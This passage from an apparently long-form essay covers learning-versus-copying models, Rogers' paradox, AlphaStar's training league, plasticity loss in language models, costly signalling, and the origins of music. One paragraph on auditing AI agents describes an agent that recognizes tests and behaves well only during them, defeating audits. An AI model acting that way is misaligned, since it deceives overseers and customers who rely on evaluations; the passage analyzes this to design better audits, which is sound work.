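If payoffs never change, the agent should learn once and then stop. If they change too fast, its knowledge goes out of date before it can make up what it lost by exploring. Between these extremes, it should explore once after every redraw. It therefore explores more often as payoffs change more often, but each trial is worth less. A short life also reduces the value of exploring. With three steps or fewer left after the trial, the agent has nothing to gain from exploring, even if payoffs never change. Real agents rarely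 get notice of a change, so they would also have to recheck options they had rejected.

### The tournament

The agent in this example can learn only by trying things itself, but animals and AI agents can also learn by watching others. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) reports a tournament that offered €10,000 for the best strategy for combining the two ways of learning and drew 104 entries.

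Each strategy controlled agents in a simulated population of 100. The world contained 100 behaviors, a few with high payoffs and most with low ones, and each payoff had a fixed chance of changing in every round. An agent chose one of three moves per round:

- Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a random behavior that the agent didn't know.
- Observe showed the agent a behavior that someone else was using and roughly what it paid. Sometimes the agent picked up the wrong behavior.
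- Exploit used a behavior the agent knew. Only this move earned a payoff.

Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round. The software replaced each dead agent with the offspring of a living one, and agents with higher average lifetime payoffs were more likely to reproduce. Offspring inherited their parent's strategy, except for 1 in 50, which received a different one. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. The strategies first competed in pairs, with each payoff having a 1 percent chance of changing each round. The ten best strategies then competed together under many different conditions.

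The winner, discountmachine, was created by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. It and three others in the top six copied rather than innovated in at least 95 percent of their learning moves. When Rendell et al. rewrote discountmachine to learn only by innovating, it finished last. In direct competition with the original, this version could establish itself only when each payoff had a 50 percent chance of changing every round.

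The organizers had not expected this result. Innovating took no more time than copying and gave more accurate information, and agents learned no new behavior from 53 percent of the Observe moves in the first stage. Copying won because agents usually performed the best behavior they knew, so copiers learned behaviors that others had already selected. With the tournament's type of payoff distribution, if a random behavior is worth 1 on average, the better of two averages 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3.

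Successful strategies also spent little time learning. They learned mostly when payoffs had just dropped, which suggested that the world had changed. The top two estimated the present value of old knowledge with this formula:

expected payoff = *w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*)

Here *w* is the payoff the agent remembers, *i* is the number of rounds since the agent learned it, *p* is the estimated chance of change per round and *m* is the average payoff of all behaviors. Suppose the agent remembers a payoff of 10 from 20 rounds ago and the average is 2. With a 1 percent chance of change, it should expect about 8.5. With a 5 percent chance, it should expect about 4.9. The winning strategy used this estimate to help decide when learning was worth giving up a round's payoff, and it did not favor novelty in general.

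### Rogers' paradox

Copiers depend on others to find something worth copying. In the tournament, some new behaviors came into use through copying errors, when an agent picked up the wrong behavior. When Rendell et al. removed the errors, strategies that only copied could no longer sustain high payoffs by themselves, although discountmachine still won when its rivals innovated. Among the ten finalists, the strategies that did best in competition tended to produce the lowest average payoffs when everyone used them.

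Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, had described the underlying problem with an imaginary species called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps study their environment and always choose the right behavior, which is worth 1, but studying costs them *k*. Others copy a random member of the previous generation for free. In each generation, the environment has a probability *u* of being disturbed, after which old knowledge is worthless on average. If a share *p* of the population copies, a copier's average benefit is:

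(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.1. Those who study always get 0.5, and the first copier gets 0.9, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. When about 89 percent of the population copies, copiers also get 0.5 and copying stops spreading. The average payoff is now the same as before anyone copied, which is Rogers' paradox.

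The average benefit would have been highest, at 0.67, with about 60 percent of the population copying and 40 percent exploring. Selection leaves only 11 percent exploring because a snerdwump that switches to copying avoids the effort of studying, while the whole population shares the loss of fresh information.

The paradox depends on learners using simple strategies. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* explains that copying can raise average fitness if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. For example, copying first and experimenting only if the result is unsatisfactory does better than always copying or always learning individually. The tournament also suggested that the effect of copying depends on skill. Among the finalists, populations that copied more had slightly higher average payoffs, while among poor strategies they had much lower ones.

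Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) analyzed the tournament further in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*. They found that copying preserved knowledge very well, sometimes for hundreds of generations. But once more than about 70 percent of learning was copying, most agents used only one or two behaviors, although the population as a whole knew nearly all 100. When agents could only copy and made no errors, knowledge collapsed to almost nothing.

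A second tournament, with 51 entries, added a move called Refine, which improved a behavior the agent already knew. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, report that refined behaviors benefited everyone in the population, but agents who spent time refining generally lost out to those who copied the improvements. The top four strategies refined only under restricted conditions. Another successful strategy refined only when its agents were old and had fewer future rewards to lose, whereas play is most common in the young. Once behaviors were highly refined, a strategy that copied once and never learned again could take over.

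### Arms races and AlphaStar's league

In these models payoffs change by chance, but rivals can also change them. Rough-skinned newts in western North America carry a powerful nerve poison, and garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance. In some places both the poison and the resistance have become extreme, because each species is part of the other's environment. But the resistance arose through mutation and selection, and a snake inherits it rather than having to discover it. Arms races in nature can therefore keep the world changing without favoring curiosity.

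AlphaStar, a program that Google DeepMind (2019) built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how an arms race works between learning agents. No StarCraft strategy beats all the others, so agents trained by self-play can easily cycle through the same strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league that DeepMind designed to prevent this.

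The league trained twelve agents at a time. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat all opponents. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would defeat the whole league. The software regularly saved frozen copies of every agent as future opponents, and almost 900 accumulated over 44 days.

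In about half of their games, main agents faced past players chosen by a rule that favored difficult opponents. If a main agent beat an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent's chance of being chosen was proportional to (1 − *x*) raised to some power. With a power of 2, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would be chosen 25 times as often as one it beat 90 percent of the time. An agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would therefore lose to players who used it and face them more often.

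In a simplified test, a league with only main agents reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full system ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players.

The exploiters would probably not have survived in open competition. They only had to find a weakness, so their strategies could be easy to beat. The software also periodically reset them to an early state so they would try something different. DeepMind kept them because their discoveries made the main agents stronger. Similarly, the owner of Branwen's fleet of robots benefits even when an individual explorer fails.

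The arms race alone also didn't produce enough exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and random changes would almost never produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use aircraft well. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained the agents on 971,000 recorded human games and kept rewarding them for following human strategies. They considered this human data critical. Much of the league's variety thus came from people who had already explored the game.

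### Networks that lose the ability to learn

AlphaStar's parameters were fixed when it played its ranked games, and its opponents didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games didn't measure how well it would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. An agent whose rivals keep learning may also need to keep learning while it works, which is called continual learning.

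Neural networks may forget old skills as they learn new ones, and they may also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that networks trained by standard methods on a long series of tasks eventually learned no better than a network with very few layers.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether larger models avoid plasticity loss. They trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they taught a copy of the model a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. The smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, learned Vietnamese more slowly right after the first cycle.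 A model with 83 million parameters began to slow only after the seventh. Every model eventually learned more slowly, including the largest, with 314 million parameters.

Larger models kept their plasticity longer, but doubling a model's size less than doubled that time. The models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed the languages instead of switching between them, so sudden change isn't the only cause. These models are tiny compared with the leading ones, and the trend might not continue at that scale.

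Other findings suggest that the loss is partly avoidable. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks keep their plasticity longer when tasks change gradually, as they often do in real life. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), raising the learning rate again, so that each update changes the network more, can restore much of the lost plasticity. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow, and counters it by training the model again on stored experience from its work.

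Companies also have a practical reason not to let each agent keep learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a working model is that it loses its certification, because every safety review and test applies to one exact set of parameters. A company with a million agents learning separately would have a million different models to test.

An agent that can't learn has little reason to explore beyond its current task. In the example with two options, it would give up 0.6 on a trial and gain nothing. But language models can also keep what they learn in written notes, so they can benefit from exploring even if their parameters don't change.

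### Who would do the exploring

The same example shows why a central laboratory might explore much more than independent agents would. Suppose *N* agents face the same two options and one of them shares the result of its trial with the rest. The group still pays 0.6, but now gains 0.2 × *N* for each later step, so a trial is worthwhile if:

*c* < *N*/(*N* + 3)

The limit on *c* is 0.25 for one agent, 0.77 for ten and 0.997 for a thousand. A company that owned ten agents would send one to explore even in a world that changed more than half the time, but ten independent agents would not explore there, because whoever tried first would lose on average. Even when *c* is below 0.25 and the first to explore would gain on average, each agent would prefer to let another go first.

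Large groups of agents under one owner already exist. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) mentions that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The paper's own experiments used language-model agents that each pursued their own reward in a modified version of the 2010 tournament. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds, and each had 4,096 tokens per round for deciding whether to observe a peer and choosing an option.

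A simple algorithm earned more when it could observe its peers, but three language models earned 30 to 52 percent less reward per token than they did alone. Only the 52 percent drop, for GPT-OSS-20B, was statistically significant. When that model's agents copied an option, it was better than the best one they had found themselves in 93 percent of cases. But groups that could copy tried far fewer options, and some agents used so many tokens thinking about whom to copy that they had none left to act. Forcing agents to search independently in 15 percent of rounds didn't give the copiers a reliable advantage over agents that worked alone.

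In another experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised instructions for themselves, which the others could copy. When agents ran on a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, all five final sets of instructions usually descended from a single early revision. When the agents worked alone, there were almost five separate lines of descent. Neither of the two models tested performed clearly better with copying than without it at the same cost.

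Language models also seem to copy less carefully than people. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents running on an ordinary language model copied a neighbor 77 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for humans. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but the link was weak for the language models (0.25). *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) gave agents 50 chances to delegate work to one of two peers. They usually committed to one within the first few rounds, often the worse one. These tasks are short and artificial, and developers could train models to copy more selectively. But Rogers' argument suggests that even a population of skilled copiers may explore too little.

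Copying from a central AI doesn't remove the problem if the AI only repeats what others have learned. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people who could experiment, copy one another or consult a free AI that knew as much as the average person. In the long run, people were no better adapted to their world than when everyone had to experiment. A laboratory that ran its own experiments would add new information, but someone would have to pay for them.

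Competing companies could pay for exploration if they kept their discoveries to themselves for long enough. Miu and colleagues found that refining a behavior was worthwhile when the refiner could use the improvement for some time before others copied it, and they mention patents as a way to extend that period. Specialists could also sell what they found. If competitors can copy discoveries immediately, we should expect mostly copying, and exploration only by large owners whose own agents gain enough to cover the expense.

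Individual agents would still have to explore when their problems were unlike anyone else's. An agent that maintains one company's unusual software can't copy answers from other agents, and a central laboratory may never see the code. But it wouldn't need to enjoy novelty. Like the best strategies in the tournament, it could start searching when its results got worse and stop when they recovered.

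## The Swedish twin study and art as a display of quality

Art may have benefited people by changing what others believed about them, whereas practice and exploration benefit an agent by changing what it can do or what it knows. Someone who sings well or carves a fine ornament might seem healthy, clever or rich, and so gain mates or allies. If art evolved for this reason, AI agents would need it only if they had to impress someone and had no easier way to do so.

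### Runaway tastes and handicaps

Darwin argued that the peacock's train evolved because peahens prefer males with large trains, and the extra matings outweigh the danger from predators. Penn and Számadó (2019) point out in *The Handicap Principle* that he did not explain why peahens have this preference.

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proposed a process now known as runaway selection. Suppose females come to prefer slightly longer tails, for whatever reason. Long-tailed males then have more offspring. Their sons tend to inherit the tail and their daughters the preference, so the two spread together and each increases the advantage of the other. Tails keep growing longer over the generations until the harm to survival outweighs the extra matings. A male's very long tail could evolve this way even if its length had no connection to his health. Later mathematical models supported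 Fisher's idea but did not explain how the preference begins.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that the tail is informative because it is harmful, and he called it a handicap. A male that has survived with a heavy tail has passed a test, so a female who chooses him can be confident of his quality. The first models of this idea failed, partly because a choosy female's young inherit the handicap along with the good genes. Richard Dawkins objected that by the same logic, selection should favor males with one leg and one eye.

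Zahavi put forward a different idea in 1977, in which males adjust their displays to what they can afford. Alan Grafen turned it into a mathematical model in 1990, and most biologists believed he had proved the handicap principle. In the model, a male of quality *q* that displays at level *a* survives with probability *q*^*a*. If females judge his quality to be *p*, his mating success is *p*^*r*, where *r* sets how much their opinion matters. His fitness is:

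*p*^*r* × *q*^*a*

*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) gives an example with *r* = 3. The lowest-quality males have a quality of 0.2 and display at level 2, while a male with a quality of 0.4 does best at level 3.69. Females judge each male by his display, so they would mistake a male of quality 0.2 who displayed at level 3.69 for one of quality 0.4.

| Male | Display | Mating success | Survival | Fitness |
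|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, honest | 2 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.00032 |
| Poor, bluffing | 3.69 | 0.064 | 0.003 | 0.00017 |
| Good, displaying like a poor male | 2 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.00128 |
| Good, honest | 3.69 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.00218 |

The larger display multiplies either male's mating success by eight. It cuts the good male's chance of survival to about a fifth of what it was, but the poor male's to about a fifteenth. The good male therefore raises his fitness by 70 percent by displaying more, while a poor male who bluffs loses almost half of his.

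Penn and Számadó argue that biologists, including Grafen, misread this model. Low-quality males are honest because bluffing would hurt them, regardless of how much honest males give up. The displays aren't wasteful either, since each male chooses the one that brings him the most offspring. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* presents a more general model in which an honest signal can leave the sender no worse off, or even benefit it directly. A passport works roughly like this, because it is cheap for its rightful owner while a forger risks prison.

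The older view has had wide appeal outside biology. Prospect's *Waste is good* calls showy waste nature's only guarantee of truth in advertising. Számadó and colleagues reply that decades of research have produced no clear evidence that signals are honest because they are wasteful. They also argue that a 1982 experiment, in which Malte Andersson changed the tail lengths of male widowbirds, shows that long tails are good investments. That experiment seems less decisive to me than the mathematics, because Zahavi also expected long tails to attract females.

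### Bowerbirds

Male bowerbirds in Australia and New Guinea build structures of sticks, called bowers, and decorate them with berries, shells and flowers. They use the bowers only for courtship. A female inspects several, mates with the best builder and raises the young alone in a separate nest. In *Aesthetic fitness*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2001) considers bower-building the closest animal parallel to human art. The golden bowerbird is nine inches long and builds a bower up to nine feet high. A superior builder may mate with ten females in a day, while bad builders attract none.

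When researchers added decorations to the bowers of satin bowerbirds, young females judged males more by the blue objects, while older females judged them more by the intensity of their courtship performance.

A male's bower may also reflect his brain's size and ability. Males that build the fanciest bowers are better at problems such as getting food out of a box, according to *The sexual selection of creativity*. Miller cites Joah Madden's comparison of ten bowerbird species and four related species that build no bowers. Across these species, bower complexity and relative brain size had a correlation of about 0.80. One species with complex bowers had a brain 80 percent larger than a non-building catbird's, after allowing for body size. Miller concludes that larger brains evolved because females chose males that built bowers. But the sample is only 14 species, and larger brains could have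 come first and made complex bowers possible.

It is less clear that bowers burden the males that build them. Science News' *Cheap Taste?* reports that Madden and Andrew Balmford found no preference among male spotted bowerbirds for ornaments that are rare or hard to obtain. Számadó and colleagues list bowers among the famous examples of handicaps that have not shown the expected burden on the animal. A bower could still be informative if it is easy for a skilled bird to build but impossible for a clumsy one.

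### Art as courtship and art as status

Miller claims that human art evolved for the same purpose as the bower. A good carving takes health, dexterity, intelligence and free time, so it shows that its maker has them. Making art also depends on the brain, which many genes help to build, so a harmful mutation in any of them could make the art worse. Small genetic differences between people would then show up as large differences in their art. This could be true even if artists aren't thinking about sex and are motivated by money or religious devotion.

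On this theory, things seem beautiful partly because they are hard to make. Miller points out that cultures everywhere admired perfect symmetry and exact repetition until machines could produce them, and accurate likenesses until the invention of photography.

Another version of the theory replaces courtship with competition for status. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that expensive things come to look beautiful because they are expensive. A ruler who pays for a pyramid gains prestige whether or not he has good genes, and the people he impresses include rivals and allies as well as possible mates. The two versions overlap because status attracts mates. Traditions of Conflict's *Sexual Selection Through Mate Choice Does Not Explain the Evolution of Art* quotes a passage in which Darwin says that men's wealth and social position largely influenced women's choices. But only the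 courtship version predicts that artistic people will have more success with mates than equally prominent people who make no art.

### Ten thousand twins

In *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (2015), Mosing, Verweij and colleagues tested the courtship theory on 10,975 Swedish twins aged 27 to 54. They reasoned that if the theory was right, musical people should have more mating success, musical ability should accompany other signs of genetic quality, and shared genes should explain at least part of both links.

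Tests of pitch, melody and rhythm measured the twins' musical aptitude. The twins rated their own musical achievement on a seven-point scale, which ran from no involvement in music to major recognition as a professional, according to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*. The researchers measured mating success by number of sexual partners, age at first intercourse, number of children and openness to short-term relationships. They used intelligence, reaction time and height as signs of genetic quality.

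Twins make it possible to estimate the influence of genes, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Aptitude had a correlation of 0.72 between identical male twins and 0.53 between fraternal ones. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation is genetic:

2 × (0.72 − 0.53) = 0.38

The full statistical model also gave 38 percent for men, and it gave 51 percent for women. For achievement, the figures were 57 percent for men and 9 percent for women, though the figure for women could easily be zero.

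Mosing and colleagues divided each significant correlation into a genetic part and two environmental parts. The approximate correlations below are the sums of those parts. A dash means no significant correlation.

| Trait | Predicted direction | Aptitude, men | Aptitude, women | Achievement, men | Achievement, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners | Positive | – | – | – | −0.06 |
| Age at first intercourse | Negative | 0.07 | 0.12 | – | 0.20 |
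| Openness to short-term relationships | Positive | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Children | Positive | – | – | 0.12 | – |
| Intelligence | Positive | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reaction time | Negative | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Height | Positive | – | 0.05 | – | – |

The first four rows contain 16 tests of mating success. One came out as predicted, eight went significantly the other way and seven showed no clear link. As predicted, men with higher musical achievement had more children, but the correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in how many children men had, and the genetic part of the correlation was not significant. The eight opposite results are also small, so musical ability seems to have made little difference to mating success either way.

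The findings on intelligence fit the theory better. More musical men tended to be slightly more intelligent, and shared genes explained a significant part of that link. But the link would also exist if musical ability were a by-product of general mental ability.

### What Miller could reply

Fourteen years before the twin study, Miller had predicted that people with more artistic ability would have more children "at least in societies without contraception". Modern Sweden has contraception, so the results for children are weak evidence against him. Contraception explains the other results less well, because it doesn't stop a gifted musician from attracting more partners or having sex at a younger age.

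Miller could also say that musical people attract better partners rather than more of them. Mosing and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and suggest that music might advertise conscientiousness or kindness instead of good genes. Miller had predicted that people would tend to pair up with others of similar artistic ability, but none of the study's measures could show this.

A third reply is that sexual selection gives one sex much larger ornaments in many animals. Yet among more than 550,000 people from 208 countries, men and women differed very little in how well they could hear melody, tuning and rhythm. Miller had already answered this point by arguing that where both sexes are choosy, as in humans, both evolve ornaments.

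Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test. Miller listed 34 predictions and wrote that not all of them had to hold. If the theory doesn't require more sexual partners, earlier first sex, more children or a difference between the sexes, it has to rest on evidence that people find musical ability attractive.

### Guitars, pianos and attraction

Some experiments provide that evidence. Marin and Rathgeber (2022), in *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited*, had 35 single women and 23 single men listen to short piano pieces. After each piece, participants saw a face of the opposite sex and were asked to imagine that the person had played it. Compared with silence, the music made women rate the faces as more attractive and more desirable to date, but made men rate them only as more desirable to date.

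Because the comparison was with silence, the music may have raised ratings by improving the listener's mood. In an earlier experiment with the same music and faces, women gave higher ratings after hearing music even though nobody had told them that the person in the picture was playing. Marin and Rathgeber also describe a better test by other researchers, who varied how well the music was improvised. Better playing generally raised ratings from both sexes, though the face mattered much more.

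Science News' *Could the menstrual cycle have shaped the evolution of music?* reports that about three-quarters of women in the ovulatory week preferred composers of complex music to those of simple music as short-term partners. Their preferences for long-term partners showed no such effect. Marin's earlier experiment, which measured attraction to faces, found no effect of the cycle.

*How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* (Wassiliwizky, Wontorra and Ullén, 2023) found evidence against the theory. Eighty people rated photographs of 190 others in two sessions about four weeks apart. One photograph of each person showed only the face, and the other also showed signs of their occupation, such as a harp or a police uniform. Seeing the occupation raised attractiveness ratings by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, but the increase was about 1.2 points smaller for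 musicians than for people in non-artistic jobs. When asked directly, however, the same raters said that artists were more attractive. People may therefore misjudge how attractive they find musicians, although the study used photographs, which are a poor substitute for hearing someone play.

Playing music can probably make a person somewhat more appealing, but there is little evidence that this appeal leads to more mates or children today. These studies leave the status version largely untested, because none measured whether musicians gained influence or allies.

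### Three doubts about displays among machines

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that displays like these would survive among advanced digital minds. First, many displays in nature serve courtship, but digital minds may reproduce by copying themselves.

Agents that reproduce by copying would not need mates, but they would still compete to be chosen by customers and partners. Copying would also reduce their need for display, because a customer who has tested one copy knows roughly what the others can do, as long as the customer can confirm that they are identical.

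Runaway selection requires only that a taste and a trait spread together, so it could happen without sex. Tim Tyler describes mate choice as one example of a wider process in which intelligent agents choose the standards that guide evolution. Suppose a developer uses one language model to grade the answers that train the next, which then becomes the grader. A slight preference for some stylistic flourish could grow with each generation until customers complained, just as a preference for long tails grows in animals.

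Bostrom's second reason for doubt is that advanced minds could prove their quality more efficiently. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on designer suits and Rolex watches. In the future, an auditing firm might inspect an agent directly and certify what it found.

His third doubt is that the displays that survive might be worthless to us, more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. He mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

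### The price of an audit

An example shows when an audit is better than a display. Suppose customers can't tell good agents from poor ones, and being believed good is worth 10. Each unit of display, such as a page of difficult verse, costs a good agent 1 and a poor agent 2. Five units would cost a poor agent 10, which is all it could gain, so it has no reason to produce them. The same display would cost a good agent 5, leaving it 5 ahead.

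Now suppose an auditor charges 1, and good agents always pass. If poor agents never pass, a good agent comes out 9 ahead, and nobody needs the verse. If a poor agent passes with probability *x*, it expects to gain:

10*x* − 1

This is positive whenever *x* is above 0.1. The audit therefore separates good agents from poor ones only if a poor agent passes no more than one time in ten. Retries make a weak audit worse. If a poor agent passes one time in five and can keep trying, it will need five attempts on average, and will give up 5 to gain 10.

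The auditor could raise its fee to 10*x*, which is less than the price of the display as long as poor agents pass less than half the time. Existing AI judges would leave little room below that price. When Yu and colleagues tested such judges, GPT-5.1 was wrong 46 percent of the time without explicit criteria and 25 percent with them. If poor agents passed an audit at those rates, the fee would have to be 4.60 or 2.50.

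An agent that can recognize the audit is a bigger problem. Language models can sometimes tell a test from real work. If a poor agent could always tell the difference and behaved well only during tests, it would pass every time, and no fee below 10 would keep it out. The auditor would have to hide its tests among ordinary jobs or examine the agent's internal workings, which is closer to the direct inspection Bostrom has in mind.

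A fine for failing would cost good agents less than a higher fee. If poor agents pass 30 percent of the time and the fee is 1, a fine of 3 is enough to deter them, because their expected payoff is 0.3 × 10 − 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.1. Good agents still pay only 1. This applies Penn and Számadó's point, since the fine makes cheating expensive without charging honest agents more. It works only if agents can't escape the fine by reappearing under another name, so an auditor might demand a deposit first.

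Flawed audits would not necessarily bring art back, because displays can fail too. If better tools cut the resources a poor agent needed for each unit of display from 2 to 1.25, good agents would need 8 units to stand out and would keep only 2 of the 10. If both kinds of agent needed the same resources, neither would gain anything from display. Photography had a similar effect on the accurate likeness, making it a weaker sign of skill, and programs that can produce verse or pictures at almost no cost do the same to much of the rest of art.

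### Proof-of-work

Computers already use a costly signal called proof-of-work. To send a message, a computer has to find a number that can be combined with the message and put through a scrambling function to give a result starting with a certain number of zeros. The only practical way to find it is trial and error. Getting 20 binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average (2^20), but anyone can check the number with one. Computer scientists first proposed proof-of-work as a defense against junk email, and Bitcoin uses it to decide who may add the next block of transactions to its records.

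At a million attempts a second, each email would take about a second of computing. A person who sends twenty a day would hardly notice, but a spammer with one computer would need almost four months to send ten million. The computing time per email is the same for both, but it deters the spammer because each junk email is worth so little to its sender. Számadó and colleagues note that differences in how much senders gain from a signal can keep it honest, just as differences in what they give up to send it can.

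Proof-of-work shows that the sender has used computing power, but it reveals almost nothing about skill or honesty. A bad agent with a large budget can produce as much of it as a good one. It also supports Bostrom's third doubt, since the calculations have no other use and no beauty that anyone would miss.

A better display for machines would be hard to produce without real ability, easy to check and useful afterward. A proof of a difficult theorem can meet all three conditions, because software can verify each step and a weak agent may be unable to find the proof however much computing power it uses. A song's quality is much harder to verify, since someone has to judge it and the judge can be fooled. Agents that needed to display their ability to one another would therefore have more reason to do mathematics than to sing.

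## The Northern Aché and the social uses of music

Music may also help people live together. Theories of this kind often assume that people everywhere dance and that they sing to their babies. In 2025 the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Kim Hill reported an exception, the Northern Aché of eastern Paraguay. HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025) puts their population at about 800.

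Hill spent 122 months among the Northern Aché between 1977 and 2020. According to ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025), he ate with them, learned their language and heard their children cry, but he never saw anyone dance or heard anyone sing to a baby, and no other researcher has recorded either. Adults sang alone, except when they sang hymns that missionaries had taught them. Men sang mostly about hunting and women about dead relatives. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* (2025) prints a translated song from 1978 in which a woman mourns her father, whose axe she no longer hears.

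Hill is unlikely to have missed the dancing by chance. Even if the Aché had danced only once every two years, at random times, about five dances would have fallen within his stays, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 percent.

### How a people could lose its lullabies

Singh and Hill think the ancestors of the Northern Aché once sang to infants and danced, and stopped after their population shrank. The neighboring Southern Aché dance and play flutes. Genetic evidence links the Northern Aché to earlier farming communities whose other descendants have dances and lullabies. The Northern Aché also seem to have lost farming, shamanism and the ability to make fire, so they kept burning sticks alight. The losses may have come later, when the Aché moved onto reservations and gave up puberty ceremonies and hunting magic.

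A small population can lose a skill by bad luck. Suppose five people know a dance, and each has a 60 percent chance of dying before teaching it to anyone. The dance has about an 8 percent chance of disappearing (0.6^5 ≈ 0.08). If fifty people know it, the risk is negligible. Bad luck explains the loss of a specialist's skill better than the loss of lullabies, which any parent might know.

More surprisingly, nobody reinvented the lullaby. Aché parents calmed crying babies with tickling, funny faces and playful speech instead. If singing to infants were innate in the way smiling is, it should have reappeared in the next generation without anyone to copy. Singh and Hill therefore compare it to making fire, which people have to invent and then teach.

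Their finding doesn't rule out an inborn capacity for music. Singh says in UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors* that people may still have evolved adaptations for dancing and for responding to lullabies. The church singing suggests that the Aché could learn new kinds of music once somebody taught them. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* also cites evidence that infants respond physically to music from unfamiliar cultures. It would be useful to test whether a foreign lullaby calms an Aché baby who has never heard a lullaby.

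### Songs from 315 societies

The Aché sing, so they are not an exception to the universality of music itself. In *Universality and diversity in human song*, Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019) searched anthropologists' descriptions of 315 societies and found music in 309. Other documents described music in the remaining six. They then examined 60 societies chosen to represent the world's cultures and found songs in all of them.

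They also tested which activities accompany song. For each activity, they compared passages about singing with random passages from the same documents. They identified activities in two ways, by the topic labels indexers had given the texts and by searching for related words.

| Activity | Topic label, song passages | Topic label, expected by chance | Related words, song passages | Related words, expected by chance |
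|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance | 1,499 | 431 | 11,145 | 3,283 |
| Infant care | 63 | 44 | 688 | 561 |
| War | 264 | 283 | 3,154 | 2,254 |
| Group bonding | 141 | 163 | 1,582 | 1,424 |

Song is very strongly associated with dance and more weakly with infant care. Its links with war and group bonding appear only in the word search. The topic label used for bonding covers all kinds of social relationships, so the lack of a link under that label is weak evidence against a bonding function.

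In another part of the study, 29,357 visitors to a website heard recordings from 86 societies and guessed whether each was a dance song, a lullaby, a healing song or a love song. They recognized lullabies 46 percent of the time and dance songs 54 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Lullabies from different cultures must have something in common. Parents might share an instinct for singing them, or they might have found by trial and error that slow, gentle singing calms babies.

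### Auditory cheesecake

The psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake" in 1997. People evolved a liking for sugar and fat, and cooks learned to combine the two in cheesecake. In Pinker's view, music similarly stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech and telling sounds apart.

Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, offer six reasons to doubt this:

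- Song-like calls have evolved separately in birds, sea mammals, primates and insects.
- Every known society has music.
- Music has a complex structure, somewhat like grammar.
- Newborns respond to rhythm and melody.
- Parts of the brain specialize in music, and some people are tone-deaf.
- Flutes are at least 40,000 years old.

They don't consider any of these sufficient alone, and several would also be true of an invention. Reading relies on specialized brain areas and can be impaired on its own, as in dyslexia, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. Fire use is ancient and universal, but people have to learn how to make fire. The Aché case further weakens the argument from universality, because it shows that even very widespread kinds of music can depend on teaching.

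Scholars have a similar dispute about visual art. Paintings and ornaments may be pleasing because they concentrate colors, patterns and faces that people already find interesting to look at, which would make art a by-product of vision. Ellen Dissanayake argues instead that people evolved a tendency to "make special", or set ordinary objects, movements and words apart through pattern and elaboration. They do this especially in ceremonies, where it can draw a group together. A carved spoon used in a ceremony fits either theory, and the philosopher Stephen Davies, in *The Artful Species* (2012), doubts that the evidence is yet enough to tell whether art is an adaptation or a by-product.

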